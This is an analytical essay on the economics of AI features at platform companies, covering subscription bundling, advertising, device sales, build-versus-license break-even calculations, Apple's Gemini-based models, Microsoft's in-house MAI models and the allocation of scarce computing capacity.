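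The split between AI features included in a subscription and those charged by use will keep changing, because the cost of a given task falls. Microsoft said in July that it had quadrupled the throughput of Copilot's workloads since the start of the year, and in October that it had added another 50%. The analyst Benedict Evans recalls in his 2024 essay *Apple intelligence and AI maximalism* that spell-checkers were once separate products and that one cost $74 in 1987. Word processors later built them in, and then operating systems did too. Summaries also seem to be becoming a built-in feature, while agents are now the expensive one.

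Consumer plans are a cleaner example of one bundle for all. According to Dataconomy's *Google adds AI tools to Workspace for free but raises prices* (2025), Microsoft began adding the features of a $20 monthly AI upgrade to its ordinary Personal and Family subscriptions in November 2024, at first in selected regions. In the June quarter of 2026, revenue from consumer subscriptions grew 24% and the number of subscribers 7%, so revenue per subscriber rose by about 16%. Revenue growth then slowed to 17% as the anniversary of a price increase passed. The number of subscribers kept growing despite the higher price, but we can't tell from this how many would have accepted it without any AI.

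Subscriptions fail to pay when customers don't think the AI is worth the money. Grumiaux's *Copilot dans Excel* (2026) reports Nadella's admission that the models had not been good enough for complex work in Excel, although companies had been paying $30 a month since 2023. Discounts also suggest that some customers doubt the product's value. Microsoft listed 30% off until the end of September 2026 for certain customers buying 1,000 to 9,999 licences, and Gizchina's *Microsoft Reportedly Plans Up to 50% Copilot Discounts for Businesses* (2026) cites an unconfirmed leak of up to 50% off for the largest customers. But seats grew by half in one quarter, and Microsoft reports that user satisfaction doubled over three quarters. The product may have reached the market before the models were ready.

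### Advertising

Advertising income is roughly the number of ads people see multiplied by the average price of an ad. AI can raise the number by picking posts and videos that people like better, so they stay longer. It can raise the price by choosing ads that are more likely to work.

Google and Meta sell most of their advertising space by auction. In a simplified version, each advertiser says how much a sale is worth to it, and a model predicts how likely the user is to buy. The platform multiplies the two numbers for each ad and shows the ad with the highest result. Suppose 1,000 people each see one ad, and half are runners and half are gardeners. Each group buys from 1% of the ads meant for it and 0.2% of the ads meant for the other, and both advertisers pay $20 per sale. If the model can't tell the groups apart, an average of 0.6% of the ads lead to a sale, so the platform earns $120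 from six sales. If it can, the platform earns $200 from ten sales with the same number of ads.

Many of the models that do this work are specialised ranking systems rather than chatbots. Language models help by interpreting posts, writing versions of an ad, and giving better information about what someone wants. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise content and ads in most countries. It gets no such information from encrypted message summaries.

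Meta told investors in July 2025 that a new ad-recommendation model had produced about 5% more conversions (sales or other actions advertisers want) on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook. It also credited better content recommendations with a 6% increase in time spent on Instagram and 5% on Facebook. Advertising revenue grew by just over a fifth in the second quarter, as Meta showed 11% more ads at prices 9% higher on average. These gains are large for a company of Meta's size, but Meta gave no details of the tests, and outsiders can't repeat them because only Meta controls which model ranks each user's feed. A company could also make most of these gains with ranking systems and no chatbot, so they aren't a return on Meta's language models alone.

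Search is a harder case because an AI answer can displace the ad. Someone who searches for "best running shoes" may click on a shop's ad, but if an AI answer at the top of the page tells them what they need, they may click on nothing. The answer also costs more to produce than a list of links. Google said in 2025 that it handled more than five trillion searches a year, and its search revenue in 2024 was about $198 billion, so an average search earned at most 4 cents. An answer that reads 5,000 tokens of web pages and writes 300 tokens would cost 0.07 cents at the list price of the cheapest Claude or GPT-6 model and 5.2 cents at that of the most expensive. Google's own costs are surely lower than list prices, but a search engine that used the largest model for every query could still lose much of its margin.

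The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 to measure how Google's AI summaries affect clicks. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when Google showed a summary, against 15% when it didn't. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits. Pew did not assign summaries to searches at random, and Google tends to show them for longer queries and questions, so part of the gap may come from the kind of search. Pew also counted clicks on ordinary results, which Google earns nothing from, so the study is stronger evidence of a loss to publishers than of a loss to Google.

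Google says its AI summaries bring more searches and that ads alongside them earn at about the same rate as before. In July 2025 it said the summaries were producing over 10% more queries of the types that trigger them. If that is right, Google earns more from those queries, before computing costs, as long as ad revenue per search falls by less than about 9%. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue from search and related advertising was 12% higher than a year earlier. Microsoft, whose search business is much smaller, attributed a 10% rise in search advertising revenue in the June quarter to more searches and higher revenue per search. Neither company shows what its revenue would have been without AI answers.

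The Gemini app gained 350 million users in a year and passed one billion in 2026, Rijo reported. When someone asks Gemini a question instead of using Google Search, Google shows no search ad. Unless the app earns something from that question through ads or a subscription, Google has moved the question to a less profitable product. That may still be the right choice if the user would otherwise have asked ChatGPT.

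### Devices and memberships

Apple sells phones, so it can profit from AI if the AI leads people to buy a new phone sooner or makes them less likely to switch to another brand. Suppose Apple makes a $400 profit on each phone and an owner replaces it every four years, which comes to $100 a year. If a new AI feature leads owners to replace their phones ten weeks earlier, the profit rises to about $105 a year. Apple doesn't charge for the feature, but it is worth offering if it costs Apple less than about $5 per owner a year.

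Apple can keep the cost low by running AI on the phone. When it announced Apple Intelligence in 2024, a set of writing, summary and assistant features, Evans pointed out that customers had already paid for much of the computing when they bought the device. The features also required a recent chip, which gave people a reason to upgrade, since 80 to 90% of the iPhones in use couldn't run them. For some general questions, the phone offered to ask ChatGPT. Evans understood that OpenAI would pay for the computing behind those answers in exchange for reaching Apple's users and a chance to sell them subscriptions.

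The plan works only if people care about the features. In March 2025 Apple postponed the more personal version of Siri, its assistant, that it had advertised with the iPhone 16. An owner who has waited a year for a feature has little reason to buy a phone for it. There is no better evidence that AI features sell personal computers. Nadella told investors in October 2026 that new Windows machines could run last year's leading models on a laptop, yet Microsoft's revenue from Windows licences sold to PC makers fell 27% that quarter. Hood blamed weak demand, unsold stock and a comparison with the previous year, when the end of support for Windows 10 had pushed people to upgrade. Any sales that AI added were too small to offset these factors.

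In February 2025, Amazon launched Alexa+, a version of its voice assistant built on language models, at $19.99 a month. It included Alexa+ free with Prime, its delivery and video membership, which cost $14.99 a month in the United States. Anyone who wanted Alexa+ could therefore save $5 a month by joining Prime instead, so Amazon used the separate price mainly to show Prime members the value of what they were getting. Amazon gains if Alexa+ leads people to join Prime, stay longer, or shop more.

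An assistant can also be popular without changing what people buy. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business, which includes the Echo speakers that run Alexa, lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Amazon had justified its devices partly by their "downstream impact", meaning what customers spent elsewhere at Amazon after getting one. But many used Alexa for free services like timers and weather forecasts. Alexa+ uses a language model that makes each conversation more expensive, so it has to increase shopping or membership more than the old version did.

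### Keeping users from leaving

Built-in AI can pay for itself without raising revenue, by keeping subscribers from leaving. A company with 100 subscribers and a monthly profit of $20 on each makes $2,000 a month. If adding AI costs $1 a month per subscriber, profit falls to $1,900. The company is still better off if more than five subscribers would have left without the feature, although its accounts show higher costs and no extra sales. The lower the cost of AI relative to the profit on the main product, the fewer departures it has to prevent. This is one reason companies with very profitable products can include more AI at no extra charge.

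Anthropic competes directly with Microsoft by letting people use Claude inside Office applications, and its further push into business software unsettled Microsoft's investors in November 2026. The Information's *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office* reports that Microsoft's internal figures on the use of those Claude features were less threatening, at least so far. The data come from Microsoft, which has the most to gain from that conclusion. But Bakos and Brynjolfsson's theory would lead us to expect something like it, because a weaker product inside a bundle can win more customers than a better one sold separately. Copilot subscribers have already paid for Copilot, so Claude has to be worth its whole price on top of that.

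The Information's *Microsoft to Debut Products Aimed at Reducing Customers’ AI Costs* reports that Microsoft has also prepared new features, including a system to lower customers' AI costs, to fend off Anthropic and other competitors. Amazon, Microsoft, Figma and Workday are among the companies offering discounts to customers who had grown tired of changes in AI pricing and choosier about their tools, according to The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI*. Such discounts may be the cheapest way to protect the rest of a customer's account, though they look like weak demand in a table of revenue per user.

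Adding AI to a product to keep its users can become expensive when every company does it. If Google and Microsoft both add AI to their office suites, each may keep its existing users without gaining any from the other. Both then pay for the computing, and customers get the benefit unless prices rise. If either company stopped, it would lose users to the other.

### Finding the return

Companies do not report these gains separately in their accounts. Microsoft publishes growth rates and occasional seat counts for Copilot, but not its revenue in dollars or its profit. In October 2026 Hood confirmed to an analyst that Microsoft had not given a new seat figure. Microsoft had also just combined Office subscriptions and the Azure cloud, which used to be in different divisions, into a reporting segment called Agents and Infra, with quarterly revenue of $76.8 billion. GitHub Copilot's growth boosted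 Azure's results in July but was counted under business subscriptions in October, so an outsider comparing the two quarters could easily mistake the accounting change for a shift in demand.

Even with perfect accounts, the return on built-in AI would be hard to measure, mainly because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the AI. A company can estimate that difference with a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group of users who don't get the feature. After a year it would compare the groups' spending, time in the product and rate of leaving, and subtract the cost of serving the AI from any gain. If 2% of subscribers leave each month, detecting a fall to 1.9% takes roughly 300,000 people in each group, by a standard rule for designing such tests. Few start-ups could spare that many users, but Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon easily can.

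Tests of AI in office software need a different design, because colleagues share documents and one person's AI use affects another's work. The company should randomly assign whole customers rather than individual employees, and run the test past a renewal date, since a business with an annual contract can't leave before it ends. A simple before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the AI from that of a price rise made at the same time, as when Google raised Workspace prices in the same announcement that added Gemini.

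Microsoft's withdrawal of Copilot Chat from Office applications created a natural experiment. Businesses with slightly more than 2,000 users lost it, while otherwise similar businesses with slightly fewer kept a slower version. If the larger businesses then bought noticeably more $30 licences than the smaller ones, the free version had been holding back sales, and if they renewed their suites less often, it had been helping to retain them. Microsoft has the records to check both, and a firm that tracks software contracts for many customers could make a rougher attempt. The comparison would be based on what customers did, but it would measure only the value of the chat inside four applications, and only for businesses of about that size.

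## Building, licensing or hosting the model behind a feature

A platform company can train the model behind a built-in feature itself or pay another company by the token for access to one. It can also license a model, or the technology behind one, for a fixed fee and run it on its own computers, or download an open-weight model and host it. The cheapest choice depends mainly on how much the company will use the model.

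### The break-even volume

Suppose a company spends F a year developing its own model. F covers training runs, researchers, failed experiments and the next version, because a model soon falls behind if it isn't replaced. Renting a comparable model costs p per million tokens, and serving its own model costs the company s per million. If its products use V million tokens a year, building costs F + sV and renting costs pV. When p is greater than s, building is cheaper if V is greater than F / (p − s).

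If F is $2 billion, p is $3 and s is $1, the company saves $2 on each million tokens it serves in-house, so it needs a quadrillion tokens a year to break even. A billion people each asking for one 2,650-token thread summary a day would use 967 trillion tokens a year, just short of that. Microsoft said on its April 2026 earnings call that more than 300 customers of Foundry, its service for building applications on AI models, were on course to use over a trillion tokens each that year. On these figures, the usage of a customer at one trillion would have to grow a thousandfold before building made sense. Google's API customers together use 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 17 quadrillion a year.

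The threshold rises as rental prices fall. If p drops to $1.50, the company saves 50 cents per million tokens and needs four quadrillion tokens. At the list price of Claude Haiku 5.5, a thread summary costs about 12 cents per million tokens, so even a company that could serve its own model for free would need 16 quadrillion tokens a year to recover $2 billion. No company would train a model just to replace calls that cheap. But a research team that trains a large model can also produce small ones, and once the company has spent F, it saves money on every request that costs less to serve than to rent.

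Using a fixed-fee licence or an open-weight model changes the fixed cost but not the serving cost. The table uses assumed costs of $1 billion a year for a licence and $100 million for adapting and maintaining an open model.

| Tokens a year | Rent by the token | Host an open model | License for a fixed fee | Build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | $0.3 billion | $0.2 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
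| 1 quadrillion | $3.0 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 10 quadrillion | $30.0 billion | $10.1 billion | $11.0 billion | $12.0 billion |

Building a model always costs more than hosting an open one, because the serving cost is the same and building has the larger fixed cost. A company that builds must therefore want a better model or more control. The improvement needed to justify building shrinks as volume grows. At one quadrillion tokens, the company's own model has to be worth $1.90 more per million tokens than the open one, and at ten quadrillion only 19 cents more. That is a good reason for the largest platforms to train models and for nearly all other companies to avoid it.

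The size of the quality difference is disputed. Many cheap models are made by *distillation*, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Semafor, drawing on the views of Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's in-house model work, argued that distilled models do well on specific tasks but fall behind across a wide range of them, so free models are a weaker alternative than they look. Customers have been buying them anyway. AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October 2026 call, reported that Foundry's revenue from open-source models had grown tenfold, but didn't give the starting figure.

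### Costs outside the formula

The formula treats the two models as equally good. Suppose using the company's own model makes each million tokens worth $1 less to the business, because people redo work or stop using the feature. This cuts the saving by $1 and doubles the threshold to two quadrillion tokens. If the loss is $2 or more, no volume is large enough. The loss varies widely by task. Both models may write an ordinary spreadsheet formula equally well, while the company's own model may do worse on a long financial analysis, so the company may do best to use its own model for easy work and rent one for the rest.

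Renting also makes the company depend on a supplier that may be a competitor. The supplier could raise its price, keep its best model for its own products for a few months, or stop selling. If there is a one-in-ten chance each year that it doubles a price of $3 per million tokens, a company using a quadrillion tokens a year would pay an extra $300 million a year on average. The company can count that sum towards F, but it can get much of the same protection by using several suppliers. Microsoft keeps the instructions, memory and tools in its Copilot products separate from the model, and Nadella told investors in July 2026 that "every model is substitutable". In the terms of Xu and colleagues' analysis, this limits the advantage a lab gains from customers' experience with its model.

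Data protection is one reason for a company to run a model itself. If it rents a model, its users' requests go to the supplier's computers, and some customers want their data to stay in a particular country or inside a network they control. The company can avoid this problem without paying to train a model by running a licensed or open one.

The option to build also gives a company bargaining power. At two quadrillion tokens a year, renting at $3 per million tokens costs $6 billion and building costs $4 billion. A lab that believes the company will build cannot charge more than the break-even price of $2 per million. At that price, the company would save $2 billion a year without training a model. But labs are unlikely to cut prices because of a threat alone, and a working model is the most convincing evidence that the company will build. An in-house model can therefore be worth having even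 while it handles very little of the company's traffic.

### Apple: a licence from a rival

Apple had trained its own models for Apple Intelligence but had postponed its more personal Siri. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology (Google, 2026). Apple had concluded that Google's technology offered "the most capable foundation". The companies did not disclose a price in their joint statement, but Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

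If Apple pays a flat fee of that size and runs the models itself, the volume of requests doesn't affect whether it should license or build, because the serving cost is the same either way. Licensing is cheaper if $1 billion is less than the extra Apple would have to spend each year to reach the same quality alone. The fee also compares well with renting. At the example prices, a $1 billion licence is cheaper than paying by the token if Apple uses more than half a quadrillion tokens a year, which is under two thread summaries a week for each of its roughly two billion devices.

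Miller (2026), in *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*, quotes Apple's software chief as saying that Apple doesn't use the models Google deploys to its customers, the infrastructure Google deploys them on, or Google Search. In MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, explains that Apple trained its models on proprietary data and then refined them using the outputs of Google's most capable Gemini models. This technique, called distillation, reconciles the two accounts fairly well, since Apple used Gemini's outputs in training but runs the resulting models.

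Apple itself describes five models that it custom-built "in collaboration with Google".

| Model | Where it runs | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, 3 billion parameters | On the device | General text and image understanding |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced, 20 billion parameters | On Apple's more powerful devices | Expressive voices, dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's chips, in its Private Cloud Compute | Most requests that need a server |
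| ADM 3 Cloud | Apple's chips, in its Private Cloud Compute | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, under Private Cloud Compute | Agents and complex reasoning |

Private Cloud Compute is Apple's system of servers that process a request without storing it or letting anyone, including Apple, see it. Apple originally built the system on its own chips but wanted Nvidia's for its largest model. MacRumors reports that Apple required a configuration in which the Nvidia chips could not read the contents of its servers. Apple now relies on Google to run at least the hardest requests, as well as to help teach its models.

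The two on-device models matter most for cost, because a model that runs on the user's own hardware has no marginal cost for its supplier (Evans, 2026), so s is zero in the formula. Fitting a useful model into a phone is difficult because a model's parameters normally have to sit in working memory. Apple keeps the 20 billion parameters of Core Advanced in the phone's storage and loads only the 1 to 4 billion that each request needs. Loading them is slow, so the model selects parameters once per prompt and changes the selection only occasionally while generating text.

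Apple's tests show a large improvement over its earlier models. Its graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to the 2025 server model on 64.7% of prompts and the older model on 8.7%, with no preference on the rest. For the on-device Core model, the split was 45.6% to 23.3%. Cloud Pro raised overall satisfaction with text answers by roughly another 10% over AFM 3 Cloud. Apple employed the graders and compared its models only with each other, so we can't tell from these results how much of the improvement came from Google's contribution and how much from a year of Apple's own progress. The only comparison with an outside model is Subramanya's statement that Cloud Pro is similar in quality to the best Gemini models, and that came from Apple, which has a commercial interest in the claim.

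In iOS 27, the new models power a rebuilt Siri, new photo-editing tools, a revised image generator, and more natural voices. Apple left the European Union out of the Siri launch (Pritchard, 2026, *Gemini-Powered Siri*).

If the agreement ended, Apple would be in a better position than a company that rents a model by the token. It has its own models, its own servers and a team that carried out the training, so Siri would probably keep working but slowly fall behind until Apple found another teacher model or became good enough not to need one. Google, in turn, risks teaching Apple to imitate its technology. Teece warned inventors about licensing to partners that could do this, and distillation is a particularly direct way to learn.

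### Microsoft: from one supplier to its own models

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and built its Copilot products on OpenAI's models. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, the early contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to independently develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that rivals or exceeds human intelligence. Only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived, and if it did, Microsoft risked losing access to later models.

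The two companies have since rewritten the contract twice. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it could pursue AGI alone or with others and that its rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032, even after AGI. An independent panel would check any declaration that AGI had been reached. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In April 2026, Microsoft agreed to make its licence non-exclusive, and OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products on any cloud (Microsoft, 2026). By then, OpenAI had already signed deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026).

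Under the April agreement, Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, up to a cap. Quartz (2026) reports the rate as 20%, citing a source who spoke to CNBC. Microsoft can therefore use OpenAI's models for not much more than the cost of running them.

Microsoft has no such arrangement with Anthropic, whose models it began buying because Copilot wasn't good enough. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, retells The Information's account. In the summer of 2025, customers complained that Copilot was buggy and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, who now runs Office and Copilot, proposed to Nadella that Microsoft pay Anthropic, an idea he says was then "heresy" inside the company. Copilot now automatically chooses among OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Microsoft's own models for each request, which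 is called *routing*.

Those contracts help explain why Microsoft most wants to replace Anthropic. Microsoft saves the difference in running costs when it replaces an OpenAI model with one of its own, and it also saves Anthropic's margin when it replaces Claude. Suleyman told Bloomberg in June 2026 that Microsoft paid Anthropic a lot and that "our goal is to reduce and ultimately eliminate that cost". The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays*, which reported the remark, attributed the focus on Anthropic to Microsoft's discounted access to OpenAI's models.

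The replacements are the MAI models, named after the Microsoft AI division. *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) introduced seven of them in June, including the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, the small coding model MAI-Code-1-Flash, and models for images, speech and transcription. Microsoft trained its reasoning models from scratch, without distilling other companies' models, so it did itself the work for which Apple went to Google. Suleyman described the aim as "long term self-sufficiency". Nadella had given investors a similar reason in October 2025, saying that Microsoft must fund its own model capability because that would set it apart in the long run (CRN Asia, *Microsoft Q1 earnings*).

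#### How much work the MAI models do

Microsoft has started with common, simple tasks. On the July 2026 call, it reported that MAI-Code-1-Flash was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks and cost much less to run. An image model had cut graphics chip costs by up to 84% in PowerPoint, and a voice model had cut them by 89% in Dynamics 365, Microsoft's software for sales and customer service. Hood said a more varied mix of models was one way to improve margins.

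Microsoft's own models still handled a tiny share of Copilot's work that month. The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models*, citing Bloomberg, reported tens of thousands of requests a week in Excel and Outlook. At 50,000, that is one request a week for every 600 paid Copilot seats. The Next Web's *Microsoft starts swapping OpenAI and Anthropic out for its own AI* (2026) also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's traffic, and that Microsoft used its own models where cost or rules about data location favoured them. Copilot Chat and PowerPoint were next, according to *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic au sein de GitHub Copilot*.

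Splitting tasks between a small model and a frontier model can save less than the small model's share of the tasks suggests. Nadella told investors that in cybersecurity, a small MAI model does 90% of the tasks and a frontier model does the other 10%, and that together they match the performance of Anthropic's Mythos model at half the cost. If all tasks were the same size and the small model were free, the saving would be 90%. It is only 50%, so either the remaining tasks are far more expensive or the small model costs a good deal to run. Companies that expect this kind of routing to remove nearly all of their bill from a lab may also be disappointed.

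#### How good they are

Most of the favourable evidence comes from Microsoft, which reported that people in blind comparisons preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to The Decoder, the benchmark results released with the model put it far behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models and about level with DeepSeek V3.2. This weakens the economic case for Microsoft training its own model, because DeepSeek V3.2 is an open-weight model that it could have hosted without paying for any training. By the reasoning in the table, Microsoft's spending had bought practice, control and a bargaining position, but not yet a better model. It is also unclear whether the spending had bought legally safer training data. Microsoft advertised the data as clean and licensed, but The Decoder points out that Microsoft's technical paper lists Common Crawl, a collection of web pages whose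 use in training is legally unsettled.

The image model did better in outside tests. The AI Economy's *Microsoft's MAI Slate Just Became a Real Portfolio* reports that MAI-Image-2.5 ranked third on the text-to-image leaderboard of Arena, a site where people compare outputs without knowing which model made them.

The models have improved since. *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Suleyman told staff in October that a new model outperformed OpenAI's flagship and had taken a quarter of the computing power. If all of F fell by three quarters, the break-even volume in the example would drop to 250 trillion tokens, but the actual drop would be smaller because salaries and failed experiments would not shrink in proportion. In the same month, Microsoft told investors that it wanted its models to come within three to six months of the leading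 ones at a fraction of the training cost. This is a sensible target for a company that mostly needs models for office work, since last spring's best model can already handle most requests in Excel.

In November, Microsoft AI claimed in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* that MAI Code 2 reached 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price. Suppose that means one extra failure in every fifty tasks, and that a task costs $1 with Sol. MAI Code 2 then saves 60 cents a task, or $30 over fifty tasks, so it is the better buy if fixing the extra failure costs less than $30. The fix probably costs less than that if a programmer notices the mistake at once, but it costs more if the fault reaches customers.

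In the announcement, Microsoft put the price of the smaller MAI Code 2 Flash at 65% of GPT-6 Luna's and 20% of Claude Haiku 5.5's. But OpenAI and Anthropic charge the same rates per token for those two models on ordinary requests, so Microsoft was presumably comparing the cost of finishing a task. That cost depends on how many tokens each model uses, so the comparison depends on which tasks Microsoft chose.

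#### Who bears the loss in quality

The Decoder objected that Copilot customers could pay the same price for weaker AI so that Microsoft can lower its costs. Suppose a request costs Microsoft 10 cents with a rented model and 2 cents with its own. If the weaker answer is worth 5 cents less to the user, Microsoft saves more than the user loses, and a lower subscription price could leave both better off. If the answer is worth 12 cents less, Microsoft still saves 8 cents, but the user loses 4 cents more than that. When users pay a flat monthly price and can't see which model answers, their loss affects Microsoft only if they complain or cancel, and they may blame themselves, or AI in general, for a poor answer.

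Microsoft has some good replies. GitHub Copilot customers still have access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Microsoft reports that programmers accepted more of MAI-Code-1-Flash's code while it used 10% fewer tokens at the median. Small models are also faster. Microsoft told investors in October that Copilot Fusion, its newer routing system, gives frontier-level quality up to 40% faster and at up to 77% lower cost. But these figures are averages or best cases on work that Microsoft chose, and customers want to know how the models perform on their own work. Microsoft could settle much of the argument by labelling each answer with the model that produced it and letting customers run the same task on another model.

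The Decoder describes a possible compromise in which MAI models would become the default and customers pay extra for OpenAI's or Anthropic's. That would make the choice of model visible, but it would turn models that subscribers now get into a paid upgrade.

#### Microsoft's own staff

Platform companies also buy many AI tools because they employ so many programmers. Suleyman told Bloomberg that many people at Microsoft were spending millions of dollars on tokens. *Anthropic’s AI services are too expensive, says Microsoft AI head*, published by longform.social, cites a May 2026 report that Microsoft was cancelling most of its staff licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at the end of June and moving engineers to its own Copilot tool.

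Cost alone could explain this, since companies with no model to promote were setting limits too. The Next Web reports that Uber used up its whole 2026 budget for AI coding in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee for each tool. If 10,000 programmers each reached that cap on one tool, the cost would be $180 million a year. Microsoft also has two other reasons. Engineers who use the company's own product every day find its faults, and the record of their work can help train the next model. In his launch post, Suleyman calls such records of completed tasks the most valuable data.

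Programmers are expensive, so if Claude Code makes them even slightly faster, the time lost under the policy may cost more than the licence, and that cost would not appear on a token bill. Moving staff to GitHub Copilot may not end the payments to Anthropic, because Copilot also offers Claude models.

### Clouds that sell rivals' models

Amazon builds its own models and also relies on Anthropic's. It announced its Nova models in December 2024, less than two weeks after doubling its investment in Anthropic to $8 billion, and it built Alexa+ on both Nova and Claude. The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* (June 2026) also covers the rise in Amazon's Anthropic costs. But Amazon's largest profits come from its cloud business, where customers choose among Nova, Claude, OpenAI's models and others, so Amazon also makes money when they choose a competitor's model.

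A cloud that resells a lab's model can earn money on both the sale and the computing. Suppose a customer spends $100 on a lab's model through the cloud, which keeps 20%. The lab then pays the cloud $45 for computing that costs the cloud $30 to provide. The cloud makes $20 on the sale and $15 on the computing, for a total of $35. If the customer instead chose the cloud's own model, priced at $60 and needing the same computing, the cloud would make $30 before training costs. The cloud gains by moving customers to its own model only if that model costs much less to run or sells for nearly as much as the lab's.

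Customers don't always pay more to use a model through a cloud platform. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs the same per token on Amazon Bedrock as from OpenAI, so Amazon's share comes out of OpenAI's income. OpenAI accepts this because many businesses already have contracts, security approvals and data with Amazon.

Microsoft earns something from almost any model that a customer might pick.

| The customer uses | What Microsoft gains |
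|---|---|
| An MAI model on Azure | The whole price, less running costs and the cost of training |
| An OpenAI model on Azure | The price, with no revenue share to OpenAI since April 2026 |
| An OpenAI model bought from OpenAI | 20% of OpenAI's revenue up to the cap, payment for any computing on Azure, and a rise in the value of its stake |
| An Anthropic model on Azure | A share of the sale, and a rise in the value of its smaller stake |
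| An open-weight model on Azure | The whole price, less running costs |

Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and it gained $3.2 billion on its Anthropic stake in one quarter of 2026. Its cloud revenue for the year to June 2026 was more than $214 billion, of which nearly 90% came from customers other than frontier model companies. The labs therefore paid Microsoft more than $21 billion, presumably mostly to train and run their models. Hood told investors that demand for Azure kept growing whichever model customers chose, because the same infrastructure could serve any of them.

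Customers who come for a model also buy other things. More than 19,000 organisations used Foundry together with Fabric, Microsoft's data-analysis service, by October 2026. If an agent answers questions about a company's sales, the cloud provider charges for the storage and database that hold the sales records, even when a rival's model writes the answers. Offering every popular model also stops customers from going elsewhere for a missing one. Microsoft lists more than 11,000 models, and the number of its customers building with models from several providers rose fivefold in the first half of 2026.

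Microsoft's protection against backing the wrong model has gaps. It lost the exclusive right to resell OpenAI's models, which used to bring customers to Azure who might have preferred another cloud. A lab that grows large enough can also bargain down the cloud's share or build its own data centres. The resale business also competes with Copilot for chips. Hood told investors in July that demand still exceeded what Microsoft could supply. During such a shortage, Microsoft can't use a chip for its own products while it is serving another company's Claude requests.

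## Dividing scarce computing power between own products and customers

When customers are waiting for chips, a platform company gives up a sale every time it uses one for its own products. The profit on that lost sale is the *opportunity cost* of the product's AI. Suppose running an AI chip for an hour costs $1 in electricity and upkeep, and outside customers will pay $4 for the hour. Selling the hour earns a $3 margin, so using it for a free feature is more profitable only if the feature adds more than $3 of profit after its running cost. That profit can come from new subscriptions, from customers who stay, or from what the company learns from how people use the feature. The company's accounts will show the $1 but not the $3, because they don't record the profit on sales that were never made.

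Leaving out the $3 can change a decision. If a free trial uses six chip-hours per person, it costs $6 to run and $18 in lost profit on sales to customers. If one person in eight then subscribes and brings in $200 of profit, the average gain is $25, so the company makes $1 per trial. A manager who counted only the running cost would think it made $19, and might extend the trial to people much less likely to subscribe. One remedy is to charge the company's own product teams $4 an hour, the same as outside customers.

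Training its own model also costs a company what it could have earned by selling the same computing power to customers. In the earlier example, a company that spent $2 billion a year on a model broke even against renting at a quadrillion tokens. If its researchers also use 200 million chip-hours that customers would have bought, it gives up another $600 million, and the break-even volume rises to 1.3 quadrillion. Serving the model also takes chips, which raises the break-even volume further.

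### Microsoft's order of priority

On Microsoft's October 2025 earnings call, finance chief Amy Hood couldn't say exactly how much the computing shortage was costing Azure, but said that "Azure probably does bear most of the revenue impact". Microsoft was first meeting the growing use of Microsoft 365 Copilot and the free Copilot Chat, along with its security features and GitHub. It was also making sure that its researchers and product engineers had enough capacity (Microsoft, 2025).

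In January 2026 Hood said that Microsoft supplied computing power first to Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then to research and product development, with "the remainder" going to Azure (Microsoft, 2026). Azure had reported growth of 39%, which she said "would have been over 40" if Azure had received all the graphics chips that came online in the previous two quarters.

The sacrifice may be larger than it sounds, because "over 40" has no upper limit and the comparison leaves out the older chips that Copilot was already using. Hood was also answering an analyst who worried that Microsoft's spending was rising faster than Azure's sales, so she had a reason to present slower growth as a choice. Nadella defended the choice on the same call, saying "we don't want to maximize just one business of ours". He wanted to compare customers by what they would bring in over the whole relationship. By that measure,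 a new Copilot customer might justify giving Copilot chips that would earn more this quarter in Azure.

A fixed order of priority is only a rough guide to the best division of computing power. Microsoft gains by moving computing hours to Copilot until the next hour there adds less than an Azure sale would. A paying customer's financial analysis may easily add more than that sale, but a free chat may not. In October 2025, Hood put Copilot Chat among the first claims on capacity, but by the following spring Microsoft had announced that it would remove Copilot Chat from Office applications for large customers without the paid licence.

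| Earnings call | Azure growth over a year earlier | What Microsoft said about supply |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 40% | Short of capacity until at least June 2026 |
| January 2026 | 39% | Demand still above supply |
| April 2026 | 40% | Short of capacity until at least the end of 2026 |
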